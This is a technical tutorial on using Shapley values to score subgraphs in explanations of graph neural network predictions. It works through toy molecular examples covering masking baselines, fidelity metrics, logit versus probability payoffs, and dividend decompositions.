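# Shapley-value scoring of subgraphs in explanations of graph neural networks

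## Graph neural networks, coalitions and payoffs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input: a set of nodes, the edges between them, and a list of numbers (the features) for each node. Molecules are a standard example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A GNN might predict the probability that a molecule is mutagenic, i.e. that it causes genetic mutations. The output does not include reasons for the prediction, so a separate procedure, called an explainer, tries to identify the part of the graph that was responsible for it.

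Shapley-value scoring is one way to build an explainer. It treats parts of the graph as players in a cooperative game and the model's output as the payoff. Each part is credited with its average contribution across many combinations of the other parts. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) used it to score whole subgraphs in a method called SubgraphX.

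### From a molecule to a prediction

Nitroethane, for example, has two carbon atoms in a row, followed by a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens (the nitro group, NO2). Without the hydrogens, its graph has five nodes and four edges.

A GNN processes this graph by message passing. In each layer, every node gathers the current representations of its neighbours and combines them with its own, and the result is its new representation. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, write the update for node $i$ in layer $k$ as

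$$h_i^{(k)} = \rho^{(k)}\left(h_i^{(k-1)},\ \psi\left(\{\varphi^{(k)}(h_j^{(k-1)}) : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(0)}$ is node $i$'s feature vector, $\varphi$ transforms each incoming message, $\psi$ pools the messages regardless of their order (for example, by summing them), and $\rho$ combines the pooled message with the node's previous representation. The graph convolutional network, a common design, pools messages using a sum with weights that depend on how many neighbours each node has, then applies a learned matrix and a nonlinear function.

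A toy version without any learned weights is enough to see what happens. Give each oxygen the number 1 and every other atom 0, and let each layer add the neighbours' numbers to the node's own:

| | Each oxygen | Nitrogen | Near carbon | Far carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After layer 3 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

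The far carbon is three bonds away from the oxygens, so its number stays at 0 for two layers, and information about oxygen first reaches it at the third. In general, after $L$ layers a node's representation depends only on the nodes within $L$ hops of it, which form its receptive field. Muschalik and colleagues prove that masking nodes outside the receptive field leaves the node's final representation unchanged.

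To make one prediction for the whole molecule, the network needs a readout, which pools the node representations and passes the result through an output layer. In the toy version, pooling by sum after two layers gives 3 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 12. For classification, the output layer ends in a probability for each class. Because the pooling includes every node, any atom can affect the prediction, even though each node's representation is local.

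### What a subgraph explanation is

The simplest explainers score atoms or bonds one at a time. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong unit, since the functional pieces of a graph are often small groups of nodes, and since nobody can convert scores for single nodes directly into a score for the group. They define the explanation of a prediction as the connected subgraph, within a size limit, that gets the highest score:

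$$\mathcal{G}^* = \text{the connected } \mathcal{G}_i \text{ within the size limit that maximises } \text{Score}(f, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{G}_i)$$

where $f$ is the trained GNN and $\mathcal{G}$ the input graph. Without the size limit the whole graph would be a legitimate answer, and a useless one. The connectedness requirement is there for the human reader, because scattered nodes are hard to make sense of. It has a price, though. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, allow any set of nodes up to a fixed fraction of the graph, and they show a mutagenic molecule where the connected search captures only one nitro group when there is more than one to find.

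Either way, the definition is mostly a placeholder until Score is specified. One option is to run the model on the subgraph alone and use its output as the score. Another is to delete the subgraph from the input and use the drop in the output. Both take little compute, but both can miss parts that work together or substitute for one another. Cooperative game theory provides a third option.

### Coalitions and payoffs

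A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of the players. A subset $S$ is a coalition, $v(S)$ is its payoff, and by convention $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Serrano (2007) stresses in *Cooperative Games* that the theory does not describe how a coalition earns its payoff. The payoffs are given, and the problem is how to divide the total among the players.

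That abstraction is what makes the transfer to GNNs easy. The players are pieces of the input: nodes, edges, features or whole subgraphs. A coalition is a set of pieces that are present while the others are masked or missing. The payoff is the model's output for its predicted class on that partial input, shifted so that the empty coalition gets 0. (For the shift, Zhang and colleagues subtract the average probability of that class over the dataset. Muschalik and colleagues note that setting the empty payoff to zero by subtracting a constant from the whole game leaves the Shapley values as they were.)

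Here is a small invented game, which will serve as the running example from now on. A molecule has three parts, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The payoff is 0.9 whenever $c$ is present, or $a$ and $b$ are both present, and 0 otherwise. So

$$v(\{c\}) = v(\{a,b\}) = v(\{a,c\}) = v(\{b,c\}) = v(\{a,b,c\}) = 0.9$$

$$v(\emptyset) = v(\{a\}) = v(\{b\}) = 0$$

For example, $c$ could be a nitro group that triggers the mutagenic prediction by itself, and $a$ and $b$ could be two fragments that trigger it only together.

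How much is $b$ worth in this molecule? The natural quantity to look at is its marginal contribution to a coalition $S$, the change in payoff when $b$ joins:

$$m(b, S) = v(S \cup \{b\}) - v(S)$$

But $b$ could join four coalitions. It adds 0.9 to $\{a\}$ and nothing to $\emptyset$, $\{c\}$ or $\{a,c\}$. Scoring $b$ with a single number therefore requires a rule for averaging over coalitions, and different rules give different explanations.

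### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule is to let the players join one at a time in a random order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restates the definition in just these terms: all orders are equally likely, and a player's value is the expected change in payoff at the moment the player joins. Write $P_i^\pi$ for the set of players ahead of $i$ in order $\pi$. Then

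$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \right]$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders. Three players have six orders, so the running example fits in a table. Each row shows what every part adds at the moment it joins:

| Joining order | $a$ adds | $b$ adds | $c$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $a, c, b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $b, a, c$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
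| $b, c, a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $c, a, b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $c, b, a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Part $a$ adds 0.9 in only one of the six orders, the one where $b$ is already there and $c$ is not. Part $b$ also adds 0.9 in only one order, where $a$ is already there and $c$ is not. Part $c$ adds 0.9 in the other four. So $\phi_a = \phi_b = 0.9/6 = 0.15$ and $\phi_c = 4 \times 0.9/6 = 0.60$.

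Listing orders is wasteful, because many orders put the same coalition ahead of a given player. The second form of the formula groups them. Fix a coalition $S$ without player $i$, and count the orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. They can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. This gives a weighted sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

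(Some texts, Serrano among them, let $S$ include player $i$, and their weights then read $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!/n!$. The formula is the same.) With three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For $c$ that comes to

$$\phi_c = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) = 0.60$$

in agreement with the table.

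Zhang and colleagues point out that every coalition size gets the same total weight, $1/n$, which the coalitions of that size share equally. In a molecule of 30 atoms, an atom's contribution on its own has a weight of 1/30 in its Shapley value, and so does what it adds to the other 29 atoms. The rest of the weight goes to coalitions of intermediate size. Computing exact values by brute force for a molecule of this size takes $2^{30}$ (about a billion) runs of the model, one for each coalition.

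### Four axioms

Why this average and not some other? Shapley's answer was to write down properties that a fair division ought to have, and to prove that only one rule has them all. In the form that most of the GNN literature uses, there are four:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full set of players. In the example, 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.90. For a GNN, this means that the values split up the whole difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with everything absent.
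- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same value, as $a$ and $b$ do.
- Linearity: if one adds two games together, the values add too. If a prediction is the average of two GNNs' outputs, each part's value is the average of its values under the two networks.
- Dummy: a player who never changes any payoff gets 0.

Sobolev's *Shapley value* gives the 1953 version, which has the same content but only three axioms, because its efficiency condition already covers the dummy players.

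Under the symmetry and dummy axioms, a player's credit depends on what it contributes, not on its size. In one of Serrano's voting examples, a parliament of 100 seats needs 51 votes to pass a law. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. Any two of the three biggest parties can pass a law together, and the single-seat parties can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The party with 5 seats therefore has the same Shapley value as each party with 46, one third, and the single-seat parties get zero. Similarly, a single atom in a molecule would receive as much credit as a whole ring if the model's output depended on it just as much.

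Linearity is the axiom with the weakest claim to being about fairness. Serrano calls it "simply a mathematical property", there to keep the solution easy to compute. The Shapley value can be derived without it, however. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced both linearity and dummy with the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, and showed that the Shapley value is still the only rule that qualifies. *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988) remarks that people have derived the same function from apparently quite different assumptions.

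Yuan and colleagues write that the axioms can guarantee the "correctness and fairness" of the explanations. They can guarantee fairness in the sense of the four axioms, but "correctness" seems too strong. The axioms govern how to divide a given payoff among given players, and they apply just as well to a badly chosen payoff. If the model's output on a half-masked molecule is meaningless, the Shapley values computed from it will still satisfy the axioms.

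### Fidelity, Inverse Fidelity and Sparsity

Whatever score an explainer uses to pick a subgraph, researchers usually judge the result with three simpler numbers. Write $f_y(\mathcal{G})$ for the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class $y$ on the full graph, $g$ for the explanation, and $\mathcal{G} \setminus g$ for the graph without it. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, lightly adapted:

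$$\text{Fidelity} = f_y(\mathcal{G}) - f_y(\mathcal{G} \setminus g)$$

$$\text{Inverse Fidelity} = f_y(\mathcal{G}) - f_y(g)$$

$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|g|}{|\mathcal{G}|}$$

Fidelity is the removal score, the drop in output when the subgraph $g$ is removed. A high value means that the prediction depended on $g$. Inverse Fidelity is the drop when everything except $g$ is removed, and a low value means that $g$ alone was enough for the prediction. If both use the same masking, Inverse Fidelity carries the same information as the isolation score $v(g)$, the payoff of the subgraph alone, because the two add up to the payoff of the full graph. Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out.

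Inverse Fidelity is negative when the model is more confident on the fragment than on the whole molecule. Zhang and colleagues report such a case from MUTAG, a dataset of molecules where chemists regard the nitro group as a cause of mutagenicity. Keeping only the nitro groups gave an Inverse Fidelity of −0.143, and keeping only their oxygen atoms gave −0.234 (lower is better). This GNN seems to have relied on the oxygens, and an explanation of the model should show that, even if it differs from the chemists' account.

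The names vary between papers. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, uses Fidelity+ for Fidelity and Fidelity− for Inverse Fidelity, and gives two versions of each. The probability version is the one above. The accuracy version is coarser because it only measures whether the predicted class changes. For example, if removing $g$ lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 in a two-class problem, the probability version shows a drop of 0.40, while the accuracy version shows no change.

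Fidelity scores mean little unless Sparsity is reported with them. *Zorro* (2021) observes that the complete input is a trivial explanation that achieves the maximum Fidelity+. *FlowX* (2022) notes that sparser explanations tend to have lower Fidelity+ and higher Fidelity−, so both scores look worse simply because the explanation is smaller. It therefore compares methods at similar Sparsity levels.

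In the running example, if $c$ is the explanation, its Sparsity is 2/3 (counting parts). Its Inverse Fidelity is 0 because $c$ alone has the full payoff of 0.9. Although $c$ has the largest Shapley value of the three parts, its Fidelity is also 0, because $a$ and $b$ together keep the output at 0.9 when $c$ is removed.

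## Defining the game: players, missing nodes and payoff

The running example gave the payoffs, but for a real GNN someone has to construct them by deciding which parts of the input are the players, what the model receives in place of an absent player, and which output number is the payoff. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) similarly classifies explainers for all kinds of models by how they remove features, which model output they use, and how they summarise the results, and the Shapley formula covers only the last of these. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) treat the masking scheme and the values that replace masked features as modelling decisions that define the game.

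### Choosing the players

Most methods take nodes as players. Zhang and colleagues prefer them because nodes often have richer features than edges.

Edges are the natural players when the question is about relations, such as which citations or friendships mattered. In the version that Heidari and Rabusseau describe, all the nodes stay in the graph with their features, and a coalition is the set of edges that are kept. The toy network from the previous section outputs 12 for nitroethane. Without any bonds it still outputs 2, because each oxygen keeps its 1. The four bonds therefore share a payoff of 10, and the other 2 is not assigned to any player. If a model only counted oxygen atoms, every bond would get a Shapley value of 0.

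Selecting edges also limits the possible explanations, because each edge includes both its endpoints. Zhang and colleagues point out that explainers that select edges could not have returned the oxygen atoms alone, which scored so well on their mutagenic molecule, since every nitrogen–oxygen bond includes the nitrogen.

Players can also be larger units. Heidari and Rabusseau suggest using predefined motifs, such as rings and functional groups, and keeping an atom in the graph as long as at least one motif containing it is present. Ten motifs have only 1,024 coalitions, and a chemist can read the result directly. However, the explanation can only name motifs from the list.

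*TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) makes atoms, bonds and rings all players in the same game. It is designed for topological neural networks, which keep separate representations for bonds and rings and pass messages between them and the atoms. The players are independent, so a ring can be present while one of its atoms is absent. This is chemically odd, but it lets researchers ask whether the model uses the ring itself or just the atoms in it.

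The choice of unit changes the scores even when the model stays the same. Suppose part $c$ of the running example consists of two atoms, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that work only together, and each atom is a player. The payoff is 0.9 if $a$ and $b$ are both present or $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both present. All four players have symmetrical roles, so each gets 0.9/4 = 0.225. Together, $c_1$ and $c_2$ get 0.45, whereas the undivided $c$ got 0.60. If a chemist compares a nitro group, scored as one player, with carbon atoms scored individually, the result partly reflects how finely the molecule was divided.

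### What stands in for an absent node

A GNN has no input that means "unknown node", so explainers handle missing nodes in two main ways. They can keep the graph's edges and overwrite the missing nodes' features. Yuan and colleagues set these features to zero in SubgraphX, while Muschalik and colleagues set each feature to its average over the graph. Explainers can instead delete the missing nodes and their edges, then run the model on the remaining graph, called the induced subgraph. Zhang and colleagues do this, as do Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*.

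It may seem like a technical detail, but the toy network shows otherwise. It has two layers and a sum readout, as before, and only the oxygens start at 1, so the average feature in nitroethane is 2/5 = 0.4. These are the exact Shapley values of the atoms under the three rules:

| Absent atoms | Each oxygen | Nitrogen | Near carbon | Far carbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature set to 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
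| Feature set to 0.4 | 3.6 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| Deleted | 3.5 | 4.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 12 |

The nitrogen's value is zero, negative or positive depending on the rule for missing nodes. If the rule sets a missing node's features to zero, masking the nitrogen changes nothing, because its feature is already 0. The masked nitrogen still passes messages between the oxygens and the carbons.

With the mean baseline, an absent atom counts as 0.4 of an oxygen. Adding the nitrogen to a coalition removes that 0.4. Each unit at the nitrogen's position adds 11 to the final sum, so the change is $-0.4 \times 11 = -4.4$ in every coalition. The total is negative because the molecule with all atoms absent scores 14.8, which is more than the real molecule scores.

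With deletion, the nitrogen gets credit for connecting other atoms. When it joins a coalition that contains $k$ oxygens, it adds $k(k+2)$ to the output, plus another $k$ if the near carbon is present. Its contribution is therefore 0 when no oxygen is present and 10 when all the other atoms are. The average over all joining orders is 13/3, about 4.33.

None of the three rows is a mistake. Overwriting features measures how much it matters *which* atom is in a given position. Deletion also measures how much it matters that there is an atom there at all. An explainer that overwrites features leaves the model with the whole skeleton of the molecule in every coalition, including the empty one. Whatever the model can infer from the skeleton alone is already in the empty coalition's output, and the shift to $v(\emptyset) = 0$ then subtracts it. No atom receives credit for it. (In a graph convolutional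 network, the absent neighbours also still count in the weights that depend on the number of neighbours.)

A mean baseline fails on some datasets. BA-2Motifs is a set of synthetic graphs in which the class depends on whether the graph contains a house-shaped motif or a five-node cycle, and every node's features are all ones. The mean is also all ones, so replacing a missing node's features with it would change nothing. Every coalition would have the same payoff and every node a Shapley value of 0, however well the classifier works. Yuan and colleagues' zeros avoid this particular failure because they make an absent node's features differ from those of a present one.

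Ideally, the payoff with a feature missing would be the model's average output over the values that the feature might have taken. Running the model once with the feature's average value takes far less computation, but it gives the same payoff only under extra assumptions. Duval and Malliaros (2021) assume a linear model and independent features when they make this substitution in *GraphSVX*, but GNNs are not linear. For example, if a feature is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the model squares it, the average output is 2, while the output for the average value is 1.

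Papillon and Miolane use a stricter form of deletion, which they call detachment. They zero the absent player's features, rebuild all the neighbourhoods without it, and leave it out of the readout. On an ordinary graph with nodes as players, this leaves the induced subgraph. The exclusion from the readout matters because, if we only cut an oxygen's bond in the toy network, the oxygen would no longer send messages, but the readout would still add its 1 to the sum.

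Even detaching missing nodes can leak information about them. In the usual construction, a ring's input features are the sum of its atoms' features. The ring is a separate player and keeps these features when its atoms are removed, so the model can still get a summary of the absent atoms from the ring. Papillon and Miolane found explanations that kept rings and discarded their bonds, which suggests that some models were using these summaries. They then trained models in which every bond and ring had the same constant features, and on a benzene-detection task the recovery of the bonds around a ring rose from 0.40 to 0.86. This removes the leak but requires retraining, so it can't be used to explain the original model.

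### Graphs unlike the training data

Yuan and colleagues overwrite features instead of deleting nodes because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. Removing an atom from the middle of a molecule, for example, can split it in two or break a ring. Bui and colleagues warn that such disconnected or pathological graphs do not occur in training, and that scores based on them may be biased. Muschalik and colleagues note that GNNs fitted to specific kinds of graph, such as molecules, perform poorly on isolated subgraphs. Both describe the out-of-distribution problem, in which a model's output on inputs unlike its training data may have little to do with how it handles normal ones.

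These inputs are common in the deletion game. Nitroethane has 31 non-empty coalitions of atoms, and 14 of them are disconnected. In a chain of ten atoms, only 55 of the 1,023 non-empty coalitions are connected. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so for an atom in a 30-atom molecule, a third of the weight falls on coalitions of nine or fewer other atoms. Most of those coalitions are disconnected.

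Sampling more coalitions, or enumerating all of them, improves the averaging but does not correct the payoff function $v$. The estimate gets closer to the exact Shapley value of a game whose payoffs still come largely from the graph fragments left when nodes are removed.

It also casts some doubt on the earlier conclusion that Zhang and colleagues' GNN relied on the oxygen atoms, which scored higher alone than the whole molecule did. A few oxygen atoms without any bonds are not a molecule, and the model's output on such an input could just be erratic. The payoff alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

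Overwriting features only partly solves this problem, because it keeps the wiring realistic but not the atoms. If a feature vector encodes the element with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, a zero vector represents an atom of no element, and nitroethane's average vector represents an atom that is 40% carbon, 40% oxygen and 20% nitrogen. Neither atom occurs in any training molecule.

An experiment by Heidari and Rabusseau shows how much the replacement can matter. They measured how widely the payoffs vary across coalitions for small molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset, using 30 molecules for each baseline. The average standard deviation was 0.20 with a mean baseline, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with all ones. An all-ones vector describes an atom that is every element at once, which evidently makes the model's output vary much more.

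Heidari and Rabusseau's method fits a compact approximation to the game. In the same experiment, they compared the approximation's Shapley values with the exact ones under the same baseline, and the two agreed closely for all three baselines (cosine similarities of 0.976 or higher). Their conclusion that Shapley values are robust to the choice of baseline therefore means only that the approximation works whichever baseline one picks. The experiment did not test whether the three baselines give the same explanation, and in the toy network they clearly don't.

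One way to reduce the problem, used by Bui and colleagues, is to run the model only on the connected pieces of a coalition and add up the outputs. Another is to change the model that supplies the payoffs. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), an explainer for models that predict missing links in knowledge graphs, describes existing solutions that train a second GNN on graphs with randomly deleted edges, so that it copes better with fragments. It also warns that uniform deletion may be a poor fit for knowledge graphs, where the relevant subgraph is usually local to a few entities. A more basic concern is that the payoffs then describe the second GNN, and they explain the first only to the extent that the two work alike.

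The evidence so far is mixed on which rule for handling missing nodes works best in practice. On the benzene task, the explanations found by Papillon and Miolane's search had an overlap with the true ring of 0.97 under detachment and 0.57 under zeroed features for one GNN design, but 0.38 under detachment and 0.65 under zeroed features for another.

### Node features as players

Duval and Malliaros's method, GraphSVX, combines both kinds of removal in one game. It mainly explains predictions about a single node $v$, such as the topic of one paper in a citation network. The players are the features of $v$ and all the other nodes. An absent feature takes its average value over the dataset, and an absent node loses its edges. The features of the other nodes are not players, because removing a node would then also remove other players. When the task is to classify a whole graph, there is no single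 node $v$, and GraphSVX scores either nodes or features, but not both.

Cutting edges can hide the contribution of distant nodes. Suppose node $w$ is three hops from $v$ and is the only node in the coalition. With its connection to $v$ cut, $w$ appears to contribute nothing. GraphSVX therefore restores a shortest path from $w$ to $v$ and gives the nodes along the way average features. This lets $w$'s information reach $v$, but the intermediate nodes now provide the connection even when they are absent from the coalition, so they lose some of the credit that the nitrogen got for being a bridge in the deletion game.

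With $B$ features and $D$ nodes as players, there are $2^{B+D}$ coalitions. GraphSVX reduces this to $2^B + 2^D$ by varying the features only when no other nodes are present, and the nodes only when all features are present. In effect, this replaces the game with two smaller ones. The first splits the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for $v$ in isolation among the features, and the second splits the rest among the nodes.

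The split version can give different scores from the full game when a feature and a node act together. If the output is 1 when $v$ has both a certain keyword and a certain neighbour, and 0 otherwise, the full game gives each 0.5. The split version gives the keyword 0, because the neighbour is always absent when the features vary, and the neighbour 1, because the keyword is always present when the nodes vary. Duval and Malliaros report that the split version gave identical explanations with fewer samples in their experiments, which suggests that such combinations played little role there. But a model that does depend on them would get a different explanation.

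### Probability or logit

The last choice is which number to read off. A classifier's output layer first computes an unbounded score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes one can work with a single logit $z$ (the difference between the two scores), and the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose that two groups of atoms each add 3 to this logit, regardless of whether the other is present. On the logit scale they plainly don't interact. To measure interaction, take the payoff of both groups together, subtract the payoff of each one alone, and add back the payoff of neither:

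$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

A positive result means synergy, i.e. the groups yield more together than separately, and a negative one means redundancy. (Shifting all payoffs by a constant makes no difference here, so the raw outputs will do.) The result depends on the scale and on where the logit starts:

| | Neither group | One group | Both groups | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
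| Logit, starting at −4 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.881 | +0.36 |
| Logit, starting at 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.998 | −0.41 |

From a base of −4 the groups look strongly synergistic, and from a base of 0 they look even more strongly redundant. The model treats them identically in both cases, so the interaction and its sign come from the S-shaped curve that turns logits into probabilities. At a base of −3 the interaction is exactly zero. Below −3, one group alone leaves the probability under one half, and adding the second raises it along a steeper part of the curve. Above −3, one group already brings the probability past one half, and the second adds less because the curve is flattening.

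The scores of the individual groups also change. On the logit scale, each group has a Shapley value of 3 whether the base is −4 or 0. On the probability scale, that value falls from 0.43 with a base of −4 to 0.25 with a base of 0, and the removal score falls much more, from 0.61 to 0.04.

This seems like a good reason to use logits, at least when studying interactions. Muschalik and colleagues use them, arguing that contributions are additive in logit space, which suits a method that splits the output into a sum. Heidari and Rabusseau also use logits, as do Papillon and Miolane. Both Yuan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use probabilities, and Bui and colleagues allow either.

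Probabilities also have advantages. The model's user sees them, and researchers usually compute Fidelity on them. On the logit scale, a group that raises the logit from 6 to 9 gets the same credit as one that raises it from −1.5 to 1.5, although only the second changes the predicted class. When the payoff is the logit of a single class, a part of the graph that adds 3 to the logits of *all* classes also receives a credit of 3, even though it leaves every probability unchanged. Using the margin between two classes avoids this problem, and Papillon and Miolane do so on one of their datasets.

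On either scale, the class must stay fixed across coalitions. Heidari and Rabusseau use the class that the model predicts for the unmasked graph. If the payoff were instead the highest probability for each coalition, it could never drop below 0.5 in a two-class problem, and a part that flipped the prediction from one confident answer to the other would seem to have no effect.

### What has to be reported with a Shapley value

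The methods in this section differ in all three choices:

| Method | Players | Absent players | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX (Yuan and colleagues) | A subgraph and the remaining nodes | Zero features | Probability |
| GStarX (Zhang and colleagues) | Nodes | Deleted | Probability minus dataset average |
| MAGE (Bui and colleagues) | Nodes | Deleted | Probability or logit |
| GraphSVX (Duval and Malliaros) | Nodes and one node's features | Edges cut, average features | Score of the predicted class |
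| GraphSHAP-IQ (Muschalik and colleagues) | Nodes | Average features | Logit |
| TopoSHAP (Papillon and Miolane) | Atoms, bonds and rings | Detached | Logit |
| TN-SHAP-G (Heidari and Rabusseau) | Nodes | Average features | Logit |

Two of these methods could assign opposite signs to the same atom in the same model, even if both computed their Shapley values exactly. The nitrogen in nitroethane has a Shapley value of −4.4 in one game and 4.33 in another. A Shapley value is specific to one game, so anyone who reports one also needs to report the players, what replaced the absent ones, and which output was the payoff.

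## What cheap removal and isolation scores leave out

Removal and isolation scores take very few model calls (runs of the GNN on one masked graph). For a subgraph $S$, the removal score is $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$ and the isolation score is $v(S)$. Four calls are enough for both: the full graph, $S$ alone, the graph without $S$, and the graph with everything absent. The merged-player value, which is the Shapley value of $S$ when it counts as a single player alongside the remaining nodes, takes far more calls to compute exactly. For a five-atom subgraph of a 30-atom molecule, the game has 26 players, so an exact value takes $2^{26}$ calls, about 67 million.

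Researchers still rely on removal and isolation scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses both to judge explanations. It fills in masked nodes with features shuffled from elsewhere in the same graph and averages over ten shuffles. In this literature, a subgraph is "necessary" if the prediction drops without it and "sufficient" if it supports the prediction by itself. What the extra 67 million calls could add depends on how the parts of the graph act together, so these joint effects have to be separated out first.

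### Dividends

The dividend of a set $T$, written $m(T)$, is the part of the payoff that arises only when all members of $T$ are present together. The definition works upwards from small sets. A single player's dividend is its payoff alone. A pair's dividend is the pair's payoff minus the two single dividends. In general, one takes the payoff of $T$ and subtracts everything that smaller sets inside $T$ already account for:

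$$m(T) = v(T) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subsetneq T} m(R)$$

Substituting the formula into itself until only payoffs remain gives an explicit version with alternating signs:

$$m(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

Moving the sum in the first formula to the other side shows why dividends are useful. The payoff of any coalition is the total of the dividends of the sets inside it:

$$v(T) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq T} m(R)$$

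Muschalik and colleagues, who call dividends Möbius interactions, note that no other way of assigning numbers to sets has this property.

In the running example, only three dividends differ from zero:

| Set | $\{c\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

The negative value corrects a double count. Part $c$ adds 0.9 and the pair $\{a,b\}$ adds another 0.9, for a total of 1.8, but the whole molecule's payoff is only 0.9.

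For the toy network one can find the dividends by counting. Take the deletion game on nitroethane, with two layers and a sum readout. Every unit in the final sum started as the 1 on some oxygen and then took two steps, each time either staying where it was or crossing a bond. A route like this exists only if all the atoms along it are present. So $m(T)$ is the number of two-step routes that start at an oxygen and visit exactly the atoms in $T$:

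| Set | Dividend | Number of such sets |
|---|---|---|
| One oxygen | 1 | 2 |
| One oxygen, nitrogen | 3 | 2 |
| Both oxygens, nitrogen | 2 | 1 |
| One oxygen, nitrogen, near carbon | 1 | 2 |

The total is 2 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 12, the output for the full molecule. Here the joint effects are simply messages that pass through more than one atom. (A trained GNN also has nonlinear functions between its layers, and these create further interactions.)

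Trained networks can have large dividends on sets of atoms that a chemist would recognise. Muschalik and colleagues computed dividends for a GNN that detects benzene rings, and in one molecule of 21 atoms the largest positive dividend was for exactly the six ring carbons. In a mutagenic molecule, they found that the nitrogen atoms alone mattered less than the interactions along the bonds of the NO2 groups.

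The Shapley value has a short formula in terms of dividends:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

To see why, suppose the players join in a random order. The dividend of $T$ is added to the payoff when the last member of $T$ joins, and that member is credited with all of it. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets an equal share on average. For part $a$ this gives 0.9/2 − 0.9/3 = 0.15, and for the nitrogen in nitroethane 3/2 + 3/2 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4.33. Both match the values found earlier from the joining orders.

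Equal shares are a convention, though. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) describe a family of rules that split each dividend among its members in other proportions, with the shares still adding up to the full payoff. They think the axioms that single out equal shares do little to justify the Shapley value as an explanation, so someone with a good reason to favour certain atoms could split the dividends differently. Most of what follows requires only that dividends are shared somehow, and the choice of equal shares determines the exact numbers.

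### Three formulas for one subgraph

A set $T$ can lie entirely inside a subgraph $S$, lie entirely outside it, or have members on both sides of its boundary. The three scores differ only in how they treat sets that cross the boundary.

For the isolation score, apply the formula for payoffs to $S$ itself:

$$v(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} m(T)$$

For the removal score, note that $v(N)$ is the total of all dividends, while $v(N \setminus S)$ is the total of those that avoid $S$ completely. Subtracting leaves every dividend that touches $S$:

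$$v(N) - v(N \setminus S) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} m(T)$$

For the merged-player value, all members of $S$ join at the same moment. A dividend $m(T)$ that touches $S$ then becomes available once $S$ and the outside members of $T$ have all arrived. There are $|T \setminus S|$ outside members, so $1 + |T \setminus S|$ players share the dividend equally:

$$\phi(S) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \frac{m(T)}{1 + |T \setminus S|}$$

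Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, derive the same weights as part of a general study of scores for groups. For a dividend that touches $S$, the fraction credited to $S$ depends on how many members lie outside:

| Members outside $S$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
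| Merged-player value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Removal score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The isolation score gives $S$ no credit for what it does jointly with the rest of the graph, the removal score gives it all the credit, and the merged-player value gives it a share. All three give $S$ the same credit for its internal effects.

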